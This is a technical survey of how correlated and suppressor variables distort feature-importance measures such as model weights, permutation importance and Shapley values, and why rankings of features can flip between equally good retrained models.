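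Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models, such as classifiers, which estimate the outcome from the measurements, from forward models, which describe how the outcome shows up in the measurements. They convert a linear backward model into a forward model by calculating each column's covariance with the model's output, and call the result an activation pattern. In the clinic example, the output is body weight, which is unrelated to the weight of the clothes, so the clothes column's value in the activation pattern is zero.

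Later work examined how widespread the problem is. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact results for two columns whose noise has a correlation of c and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂. The best model uses x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and subtracts the estimate, so the ratio of the weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

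With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1. Most of the popular attribution methods studied also assign importance to the suppressor. The activation pattern and a few other methods that account for correlations in the training data assign it zero importance. These results cover only a linear problem with a suppressor that is unrelated to the outcome.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested attribution methods on 100 data sets, each with 1,000 artificial images whose 64 pixels served as columns. Two patches on the left of each image contained information about its class. A distracting pattern covered one of these patches and another on the right, where no pixel was related to the class. They trained logistic regressions and used AUC to measure how well each method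 ranked class-related pixels above the others. Permutation importance and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around it, levelled off at about 0.6. Activation patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

This benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the class. The classifiers used pixels on the right to remove the distracting pattern, so a method that reported exactly which pixels they used would score lower.

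### What a suppressor's weight describes

Defenders of linear models can reply that a suppressor's weight correctly describes the model, and that people go wrong only when they treat it as a fact about the world. This reply follows Räz's distinction between the two kinds of understanding. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It holds that learning about a phenomenon from a model's parameters requires the model to predict well and every variable, relation and parameter in it to represent something in the phenomenon.

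An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, supports this reply. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but patients have eaten breakfast. In their invented data, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes, which affects 15% of patients. Working through the probabilities shows that the best model is a logistic regression:

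log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

The negative coefficient on breakfast carbohydrate describes a real difference between patients with the same glucose reading. At a reading of 125, a patient who ate no carbohydrate has a 99.8% chance of diabetes, while one who ate 60 units has only a 3% chance, because the breakfast accounts for most of the second patient's rise in glucose. Removing the coefficient would therefore lead to wrong diagnoses, even though it does not mean that a large breakfast protects anyone.

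If a patient eats 10 more units of carbohydrate, glucose rises by 4. That rise adds 1.6 to the log-odds, and the carbohydrate term subtracts 1.6. The prediction correctly stays the same, because breakfast doesn't cause diabetes.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026) that describing a model correctly is not enough for most of the purposes people have in mind. The formula alone does not show whether weights of 1 and −1 cancel noise, as in the clinic, or combine two separate pieces of information, as when a model subtracts spending from income to predict savings. They accept that simple models can make some interpretations easier, and that a developer who wants to remove unused columns needs to know only which ones the model uses.

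Their hiring example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a test gives women five points fewer than equally able men, and a model corrects the gap by adding five points for women. An auditor who sees a weight on sex might call the model discriminatory, but deleting the weight would bring back the test's bias. Although the auditor has read the model correctly, they also need to know how the test scores arose.

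The critics' proposed criterion, that a method should call a column important only if the column is related to the outcome by itself, misses columns that matter only in combination. If two columns each take the value −1 or 1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither is related to the outcome alone, but together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe accept for this reason that judging columns one at a time is insufficient.

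Recent proposals try to separate suppression from other effects. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to the curves of additive models. In slides from March 2026, Clark and colleagues apply the method to a model of hospital deaths. The method identifies one column that is unrelated to death but that the model uses, another that the model uses in the opposite direction to its association with death, and a third that predicts death by itself but that the model ignores.

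Martin and Haufe instead modify Shapley values by asking how a column would relate to the outcome if someone set the other columns to chosen values. If a doctor controlled a patient's glucose directly, the reading would no longer reflect either breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast correctly gets no credit. According to the slides, using this method on real data changed the apparent effect of BMI from lowering the risk of diabetes to raising it. The method requires a diagram of which columns affect which others, which analysts often cannot provide, and it assumes that no unrecorded factor affects several columns.

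It is unclear how often suppressors cause serious misreadings in practice. Wilming and colleagues say their effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Meaningful column names make suppressors easier to recognise, since a reader who knows that carbohydrate raises blood glucose can work out why its coefficient is negative.

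## How correlation distorts permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one column is shuffled. It doesn't use coefficients, but correlation can still distort it, because shuffling a column removes its relationship with the other columns as well as with the outcome. This can create combinations of values that could not exist.

Suppose a hospital's table covers 100 men and 100 women, 20 of whom are pregnant, and the outcome is whether a patient needs antenatal care. One tree asks only whether the patient is pregnant. Another asks about sex first and then asks only the women about pregnancy. Both trees are right about all 200 patients. Shuffling the pregnancy column gives each patient a 10% chance of being labelled pregnant, whatever their sex, with these results on average:

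| | Tree that asks only about pregnancy | Tree that asks about sex first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on pregnant women | 18 | 18 |
| Errors on other women | 8 | 8 |
| Errors on men | 10 | 0 |
| Error rate after shuffling | 18% | 13% |

The first tree sends "pregnant" men to antenatal care and the second doesn't, so pregnancy gets different importance scores in two trees that make the same predictions for every real patient. The difference comes entirely from the pregnant men, and no data could show which tree handles them correctly. Predicting on combinations unlike any in the training data is called extrapolation.

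### Answers from distant neighbours

A tree makes a prediction for every possible combination of feature values, because its regions cover them all. The prediction is the average outcome of the training cases in the same region, and for an unusual combination those cases may have very different feature values.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1 and are nearly equal in every case, and the outcome equals x₁. Shuffling x₂ might produce a case with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1. A tree that splits mainly on x₁ groups this case with training cases where both columns are near 0.9, and predicts about 0.9. A tree that splits mainly on x₂ groups it with training cases where both are near 0.1, and predicts about 0.1. Both kinds of split work almost equally well on the training data, so a forest usually contains both. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes the forest's predictions, even though x₂ has no effect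 of its own on the outcome.

Neural networks that make nearly the same predictions on familiar cases can make very different ones on unfamiliar cases, such as the rows created by shuffling a correlated column. This variation adds to the squared error after shuffling, so it also tends to raise the importance of correlated columns.

One simulation that researchers use to study this has ten columns, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 2,000 cases. The outcome is

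y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

When the columns were independent, linear models, forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the first five columns should still have tied if importance followed the coefficients. Linear models kept the right order, but forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ too high.

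Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the simulation 50 times in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). The forests again gave the pair too much importance, but the networks' scores stayed close to those for independent columns. The networks explained about 99% of the variance on new cases and the forests 85%, so the networks had probably learned something close to the true formula, which also works for unusual combinations of values.

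The forests may also favour the pair for a reason other than extrapolation. Two columns with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 together contribute 3.8 times the variance of one column to the outcome, compared with 2 times if they were independent. This makes splits on either column look more useful during training.

### What protects linear models

The earlier formula for a linear model's permutation importance, 2β²σ², still holds when the columns are correlated. It requires only that the model's errors be uncorrelated with the shuffled column, which least squares guarantees on the training cases. A linear model applies the same coefficients to the unfamiliar combinations of values that shuffling creates, so the ranking depends only on those coefficients and the columns' variances.

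This protects the ranking only for a given set of coefficients. The earlier example with two identical columns and the outcome y = 2x had several perfect models. If x has a variance of 1, their permutation importances are as follows:

| β₁ | β₂ | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 50 | 18 |

The formula describes each model correctly, but the data are not enough to choose between them. When columns are strongly correlated but not identical, the coefficients vary from sample to sample, and squaring them makes the differences larger.

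When columns are correlated, small errors in the coefficients can also make an irrelevant column appear important on new cases. Suppose the true outcome is x₂, but training produced 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, and the two standardized columns have a correlation of 0.9. Before shuffling, the two coefficient errors nearly cancel, and the average squared error is 0.002. Shuffling x₁ stops them from cancelling and raises the average squared error to 0.02, so x₁ appears to matter. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated, the same coefficients would give x₁ an average importance of zero on new cases. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion) proves that collecting more test cases doesn't remove this false importance, because the coefficients were fixed during training.

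They also tested neural networks on 300 cases with 100 columns in ten correlated blocks. As the correlation within blocks increased to 0.8, significance tests based on ordinary shuffling marked too many irrelevant columns as important. The shuffling scores still ranked the relevant columns above the irrelevant ones about as well as a corrected method did.

### Inflation and masking

Some papers report that correlation inflates permutation importance, while others report that it hides important columns. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes both effects. A column can score highly even if it adds little to the others, and an important column can score poorly because the model can make the same prediction from other columns.

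The first two rows of the table above show how one score can be both too high and too low. If the model uses a single copy of x, that copy's importance is 8. If the model splits the coefficient equally between two copies, each copy's importance is only 2, because each masks the other. But even 2 is too high if importance should measure what a copy adds to the other, since neither adds anything. Claims that correlation inflates importance often use a different comparison from claims that it masks importance.

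Depending on the data, correlation can also inflate permutation importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found this in a simulation with 12 columns. Four columns had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent. Three of them had coefficients of −5, −5 and −2, and the remaining five had coefficients of 0. The correlated columns scored higher than independent columns with coefficients of the same size, and even the correlated column with a coefficient of 0 received substantial importance.

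One reason is that the first split in a tree considers each column alone. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) calculated that x₄ has a correlation of about 0.79 with the outcome, while x₅, whose coefficient is −5, has one of only −0.36. At the first split, x₄ is therefore the better predictor. It loses most of this advantage lower down, once the tree has split on x₁ or x₂. x₄'s importance was inflated most when only one or a few randomly chosen columns were available at each split, because x₄ then often appeared without the columns for which it was a proxy.

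The inflation also depends on the correlated columns affecting the outcome in the same direction. If the coefficient of x₂ were −5 instead of 5, its effect would mostly cancel that of x₁, and the correlation between x₄ and the outcome would fall to about 0.23. A forest would then be much less likely to split on x₄ early.

When none of the 12 columns affected the outcome, Nicodemus and colleagues found almost no inflation. Correlated columns also competed with one another for places in the trees, so the forests chose the strong independent columns slightly more often across all the splits. Correlated columns therefore gain importance mainly when at least some of them are related to the outcome, which reconciles much of the earlier disagreement.

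Masking is most likely when several columns carry the same information about a single effect. Zhou and colleagues give an example from the wheat-kernel data, where somebody had calculated a kernel's compactness from its area and perimeter:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

Compactness by itself helps distinguish types of wheat, but its permutation importance in a forest was nearly zero. When its values were shuffled, the forest could still rely on the other measurements. Adding BMI to a table with height and weight could likewise leave all three with low scores, even if body size were as relevant to the outcome as before.

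### Choosing a score for the question

To keep pregnant men from affecting the score for pregnancy, we can shuffle pregnancy only among women. Both trees then make 32 errors on average, so both give pregnancy an importance of 16 percentage points. Shuffling a column only among cases that are similar in the other columns is called conditional permutation.

Strobl and colleagues use the forest's splits to find similar cases. For each tree, they take all the cut-offs on columns correlated with the one being scored. They use these cut-offs to divide the rows into groups, and shuffle the scored column only within each group. In their simulation, x₁ and x₂ then scored about the same as x₅ and x₆, and the score of x₄ fell sharply but stayed too high.

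The correction has other flaws. Nicodemus and colleagues found that, with larger trees, conditional scores could favour the independent columns instead. The calculation was also so slow that they ran it on only 500 of their 2,000 cases. Chamma and colleagues propose a version that works with any model. They predict a column from the others, shuffle only the part the prediction missed, and add the shuffled part back to the prediction. In their tests, this kept false positives at the intended rate.

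Dropping a column and retraining also avoids impossible cases. It measures how much worse a new model would do without the column. For a linear model with two correlated columns, the expected increase in squared error is approximately

β_i² × variance of column i × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. Conditional permutation gives twice this amount. With a correlation of 0.9, both scores keep only 19% of the value they would have if the columns were independent, because the remaining column can do most of the work.

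A third option is to shuffle correlated columns as a group, keeping each case's values together so that the pairs remain realistic. For x₁ and x₂ in the ten-column simulation, the group's importance would be about 0.63. In a linear model, each column alone gets 0.17, and x₁₀, the column with the largest coefficient, gets 0.375. The pair is therefore more important than any other column in the table, which can't be seen from the single-column scores.

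The two identical columns, each with a coefficient of 1, show how much the choice matters:

| Method | What it measures | Score for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | Harm to this model from wrong values in one column | 2 |
| Conditional shuffling | Use this model makes of information found only in this column | 0 |
| Dropping and retraining | Harm to a new model from losing this column | 0 |
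| Shuffling both copies together | Harm to this model from wrong values in the whole group | 8 for the pair |
| Removing the other copy, retraining, then dropping this one | What this column could contribute without its stand-in | 4 |

A score of zero in the second or third row means the column is redundant, but the model still uses it, with a coefficient of 1. Deleting every column with a conditional score near zero would remove both copies and lose all the information about the outcome.

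*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) studies how correlation affects permutation importance in additive models. It recommends repeatedly removing low-ranked columns and recalculating the scores, which is safer than making a single cut. If ten identical columns share a coefficient equally in a linear model, each has only a hundredth of the importance that a single copy would have, so a single cut might remove them all. If an analyst removes the copies one at a time, the remaining ones take over each removed copy's share of the coefficient, and their scores rise.

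A high score for a stand-in is sometimes useful. Genetic markers that lie close together on a chromosome are often correlated, and Nicodemus and colleagues note that high scores for a whole group of markers can help researchers find the region that contains the one with a real effect. They then need a conditional comparison to narrow the search. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls a high score for a column with no effect of its own "not outright wrong", though it may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

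Strobl and colleagues describe a case where a conditional score is more useful for understanding the world. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears when researchers compare patients who were equally ill. Complication rates might score highly in a model because they indicate how ill a hospital's patients are. Once the table includes a column for how ill patients are, the complication rate adds little. A conditional score still does not establish what causes deaths, since the table may lack other relevant columns.

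### Recent tests and corrections

Zhou and colleagues try to undo masking. To score a column, they remove the columns that correlate with it among cases with the same outcome, then compare forests with and without it (the last row of the table above). In the wheat data, the scores of area, perimeter and the length of the kernel's groove rose substantially, and that of compactness rose slightly. In data on heart disease, the scores of age and sex rose from near zero.

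The evidence for this correction is weaker than the evidence from simulations with known coefficients. Zhou and colleagues judge the new scores mainly by whether they agree with what experts know, for example that age affects the heart. But age can be medically important and still add no information to a table whose other columns already record the damage that comes with age. A second version of their method, which sorts all the columns into separate groups, also gave different results. The first version raised the score for groove length considerably, while the second left it unchanged.

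*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a test that flags unreliable permutation scores but doesn't correct them. The test measures the average distance from each shuffled case to the training cases that share a leaf with it. It then compares this distance with the one obtained by shuffling an added column of random numbers that is independent of the rest of the data. If shuffling a real column moves cases unusually far from the training cases in their leaves, the forest is probably extrapolating.

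In simulations with 500 cases, the test gave two correlated columns p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the independent columns had median p-values well above 0.5. It also worked when one column was the sine of a random angle and the other was its cosine. Those columns have a correlation of zero, but each nearly determines the other, so a check based only on Pearson's correlation would have missed the problem. In a real table of 178 wines with 13 chemical measurements, p-values were low for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol. The ordinary scores of these four columns were much higher than their conditional scores.

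The test loses its power in tables with many columns, because every case is far from its neighbours. Foote and Krizanc saw this in simulations with no more than 250 columns, and gene-expression tables can have thousands. They suggest combining the genes into a few weighted sums before testing. They reduced 630 genes to seven sums for data on prostate cancer, but the test was still inconclusive with only 34 held-out patients. The sums may also be harder to understand than the original columns.

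Another approach changes each value by only a small amount. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) divide a column's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, they move the column's value from the lower edge to the upper edge, leave the other columns unchanged, and record the change in the prediction. They average these changes within each interval and add up the averages across intervals to get a curve, whose variance is the column's importance. A second version also measures how the changes differ between cases, so it captures interactions too.

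For a linear model, the score is β_i² times the column's variance, however strongly the columns are correlated. This is half the ordinary permutation score, but it requires much less extrapolation. Zhu and Apley tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases in which x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9. They designed the outcome so that x₁ and x₂ should tie for first place, x₃ should come third and x₄ should score zero. The table gives the square roots of the scores for a random forest:

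| Column | Ordinary permutation | Accumulated local effects, with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| x₂ | 1.87 | 1.65 |
| x₃ | 2.01 | 1.24 |
| x₄ | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Ordinary permutation wrongly ranked x₃ above x₂ for one model but ranked them correctly for a neural network, even though the two models were about equally accurate on realistic cases. Scores based on local effects were similar for both models.

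The advantage was less obvious on real data. Zhu and Apley trained a neural network on 17,333 hours of records from a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, and both methods ranked the hour of the day first and whether it was a working day second. The local effects did show that working days mattered mostly through interactions, with an importance of 0.09 without them and 0.56 with them, because the morning and evening peaks disappear on days off.

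Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling. They convert each column's values to ranks and then to values from a normal distribution, predict each column from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back to the original scale. The new values cannot fall outside the column's observed range. If the columns' dependence has the same form as in a joint normal distribution, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones.

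Another test used data about house prices in 506 areas around Boston and a linear regression that included products of pairs of columns. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Restricted shuffling reduced the score to 0.72. The formula that protects linear models does not apply here, because shuffling can create impossible combinations of values that make a product extremely large. Extrapolation had little effect on the forest in this data set. A forest averages observed prices, so it cannot predict a price outside their range. It can still assign importance to the wrong column, as it did in the simulation.

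These two recent corrections differ on which score is correct. In the ten-column simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues treat about 0.033 as the correct score for x₁ and x₂, down from 0.167 when the columns are independent. This would rank the pair below every column except x₆, which has no effect. One of their scores based on local effects gave the pair the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, so it did not match that target.

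Zhu and Apley would consider that tie correct, because all five columns have the same coefficient. They object that conditional scores can rank a column with a large coefficient below one with a much smaller coefficient, just because the first column is correlated with another. The objection is good if the aim is to understand how a model uses its columns. If a hospital wants to know whether a blood test is worth buying when it already has a similar one, the low conditional score is more useful. Local effects also depend on the coefficients that training happened to produce. For the identical columns with coefficients of 5 and −3, local effects give scores of 25 and 9, although either column alone would have been enough.

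## Shapley values and unstable rankings under correlation

Two trees in an earlier example made the same prediction for every borrower, but late payments accounted for 20 percentage points in one and 40 in the other, because the trees split on late payments and debt in different orders. Averaging over both orders gives each column 30 points. This average is the column's Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are columns, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

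To calculate it, we reveal a case's columns one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected prediction, and repeat this for every possible order:

Shapley value of column i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of columns revealed before column i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those columns are known. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Columns that always contribute equally get equal values. A column that never changes v gets zero. If a model is the sum of other models, each column's value is the sum of its values in those models.

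Shapley values take a lot of computation. A table with 28 columns has 268 million possible sets S, so software usually works from a sample of them. To rank columns globally, people usually average each column's absolute Shapley value over many cases.

### Two ways to hide a column

A model needs a value in every column, so calculating v(S) requires a rule for filling in the hidden columns. The interventional version uses values from randomly chosen cases, which breaks the link between known and hidden columns, as shuffling does. The observational version keeps the link by using values from cases that match the case being explained in the known columns.

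Suppose x₁ and x₂ follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the model is f(x) = x₁, which ignores x₂ completely. For a case where both columns equal 1, the expected predictions are as follows:

| Known columns | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The observational version then expects a prediction of 0.9, because cases with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.9. If x₁ comes first, it gets all the credit in both versions. If x₂ comes first, it gets nothing in the interventional version but 0.9 in the observational version, which leaves only 0.1 for x₁. Averaging the two orders gives these Shapley values:

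| Version | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Observational | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The observational version therefore gives nearly half the credit to a column that the model never uses. This does not break the rule about columns that never change v, because learning x₂ changes what we expect f to be, even though changing x₂ has no effect on f.

The observational values also depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. If we left out x₂, the credit for x₁ would rise from 0.55 to 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example with BMI. Their linear model used survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI was not in the model, so its interventional value was zero. When they added BMI to the observational explanation, it received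 credit and the other columns received less.

In a linear model, a column's interventional Shapley value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), no matter how strongly the columns are correlated. The loan applicant's attributions of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5 in the earlier example are therefore interventional Shapley values.

### Which version is correct?

The developers of SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, defined the observational version but calculated the interventional one as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the observational version more closely. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version was the correct definition.

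One argument for interventional Shapley values is that a model's inputs cause its output but don't affect each other. An applicant's real debts and late payments may influence each other, but changing the debt ratio entered into the model leaves every other entry as it was. To find out how an input affects the output, we should therefore change that input and leave the distribution of the others alone, as the interventional version does. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the model.

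Aas and colleagues instead treat v(S) as the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the columns in S. For someone who knows that x₂ = 1, the observational guess of 0.9 has the lowest expected squared error, and guessing 0 is an avoidable error. The interventional version also makes the model extrapolate, as shuffling does. People can exploit this extrapolation to hide a model's bias from its explanations, as Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) note in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*.

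Simulations cannot settle the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values, because each group measured errors against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues treated the interventional value, β_i(x_i − μ_i), as correct for linear models, while Aas and colleagues used the exact observational value. Each group found its preferred version more accurate.

The choice between observational and interventional Shapley values can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict mortgage defaults from 28 hand-engineered columns, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation of a year of daily account balances. The two versions largely agreed on columns that were nearly independent of the rest, but not on the maximum checking account balance, which was correlated with many other columns. Aas and colleagues then sorted the columns into 12 correlated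 groups and added up the Shapley values in each. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other in the observational version and lowered it more than any other in the interventional version.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two ways of calculating v agree only when the columns are independent. They want researchers to report which one they used, along with other choices such as the reference point.

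### A test with loans and a test with genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the goal is to explain a particular model or to learn about the process that produced the data. They ran one test for each goal.

For the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value. They then replaced the values in up to ten columns with the column averages, one at a time in order of rank, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

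This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a column to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly β_i(x_i − μ_i), so the interventional ranking puts the most effective changes first by definition. The test does show that observational values can mislead applicants, since changing a column that the model doesn't use doesn't change its prediction. But the test also relied on the assumption that applicants can change one column and keep the rest fixed, and someone who pays off a loan may change several at once.

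For the second test, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, ranked all the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, and counted how many of the 40 ranked at or above each position. The observational ranking included more of them throughout.

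Lasso can drop a gene that affects the outcome and keep a near-duplicate neighbour that doesn't. The dropped gene then has an interventional Shapley value of zero, but its observational Shapley value includes some of the neighbour's credit. Observational values also give some credit to genes with no effect, so ranking genes by these values is better for choosing which to study further than for deciding which affect the outcome.

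Changing the model worked about as well as changing the type of Shapley value. Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to spread weight across correlated columns. Using interventional values, they found more of the 40 genes with the elastic net than with the lasso. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

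Michiels and colleagues describe two situations in which the model f = x₁ needs different explanations. In a court, x₁ might record whether a person has reoffended before, and x₂ their race. The interventional values show that the model does not use race. In a hospital, x₁ might be a high heart rate and x₂ obesity. A patient might want to know that obesity is linked to the predicted risk through heart rate, even though the model uses only heart rate.

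To serve both needs, they split each observational value into a direct part and a part that comes through other columns. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, all of the 0.55 for x₁ is direct, and all of the 0.45 for x₂ comes through x₁. A reader can then see that the model doesn't use x₂.

Interpreting the 0.45 in the hospital example still requires an assumption about causes. The value would be the same whether obesity raised the heart rate, a high heart rate led to obesity, or a third factor caused both. Only in the first case would losing weight lower the predicted risk. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates direct and indirect causal effects but, like Martin and Haufe's method, requires a causal diagram.

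### Many good models, many rankings

Everything so far concerns a single trained model, but a lender will eventually retrain, perhaps with new data or just a different random seed. The new model may rank the columns differently without predicting any better or worse. Breiman called having many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. His three regression equations, which had nearly equal errors but used mostly different columns, were an example. The two identical columns with the outcome y = 2x are an extreme case, because a perfect model can rank either one first.

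Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can have all three of these properties when such models exist:

- It is faithful to each model, so a column with more credit in that model ranks higher.
- It is stable, so it stays the same whichever of the models we look at.
- It is complete, so it puts one column above the other in every pair.

The proof uses two columns, j and k, and two models. Column j gets more credit in the first model, and k gets more in the second. A complete ranking has to place one column above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places k above j instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

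The argument does not use the formula for Shapley values, so it also applies to permutation importance and coefficient sizes. It assumes only that two such models exist, so the main task is to show when they do. Caraker and colleagues derive their existence from symmetry. If swapping two columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the training procedure treats all columns alike, each of the two must rank above the other in half of the trained models, apart from ties.

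Although the theorem's subtitle mentions collinearity, this reasoning doesn't really depend on it. Two unrelated columns with exactly equal effects would also swap places when a lender retrained on new samples. Correlation matters because it makes the division of credit less certain, so columns with clearly different effects can swap too. The table gives the share of disagreements between retrained models in one set of simulations, where the maximum under perfect symmetry is 50% apart from random variation:

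| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another set of simulations with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found no disagreements once the effects differed by 0.2.

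Correlated columns can also have a stable ranking in real data. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in a table of 32,581 loans, even though borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history length.

A ranking can also make a small disagreement look large. Suppose one model is f = x₁ and another is f = x₂, again with a correlation of 0.9 and both columns equal to 1. From the first model to the second, the interventional values for x₁ and x₂ change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, while the observational values change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. Both rankings reverse, but each observational value changes by only 0.1. Caraker and colleagues are right that observational values do not make the ranking stable when the columns play equal roles, but this instability matters much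 less to someone who reads the values instead of the ranks.

### How unequal the credit becomes

Caraker and colleagues also estimated how much more credit one of two equally useful columns receives in a single model. Their results rest on stronger assumptions than the theorem does:

| Model | Larger credit divided by smaller credit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1 / (1 − ρ²) | The column used first absorbs everything the two share |
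| Lasso | Infinite | Lasso keeps exactly one column from each correlated group |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as the number of trees grows | Each tree is equally likely to favour either column |

In boosting, each new tree learns from the errors of the earlier trees. If the first tree uses x₁, it removes much of the pattern that x₂ could have explained, so later trees gain less from using x₂. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, traces the concentration of credit to this dependence between trees. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but when Caraker and colleagues counted splits in real boosted models, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one question, 1.3 for trees three questions deep and 2.5 for trees ten questions deep. The formula also assumes that credit is proportional to the number of splits, which was only roughly true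 in their tests. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

The assumption about lasso is false in general. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and both columns are standardized with a correlation of 0.5. If λ is the strength of the penalty, lasso on a very large sample gives both columns the same coefficient:

1 − λ / (1 + 0.5)

With λ = 0.3, both coefficients are 0.8, so their ratio is 1. When two features are near-duplicates, lasso often drops one, which makes the ratio infinite.

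The forest result depends on an informal argument that random differences between trees cancel out. But all the trees are trained on samples of the same data, so if x₁ happens to fit that data slightly better than x₂, adding trees won't remove its advantage. A ratio very close to 1 still puts one column first, so forests can share credit fairly and yet have an unstable ranking.

### How often rankings change

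Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public data sets, then examined every pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which column mattered more. By this standard, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% among those with 20 or more.

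A data set counted toward the 68% if it had even one unstable pair of columns, which could have been the pair in 40th and 41st place. The figure therefore does not mean that the most important column changed in 68% of the data sets. Larger tables also have more pairs, which explains at least some of the difference between small and large tables.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs with a true disagreement rate of exactly 10%. But a pair with a true rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of wrongly appearing unstable. If a table had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would appear unstable about 90% of the time.

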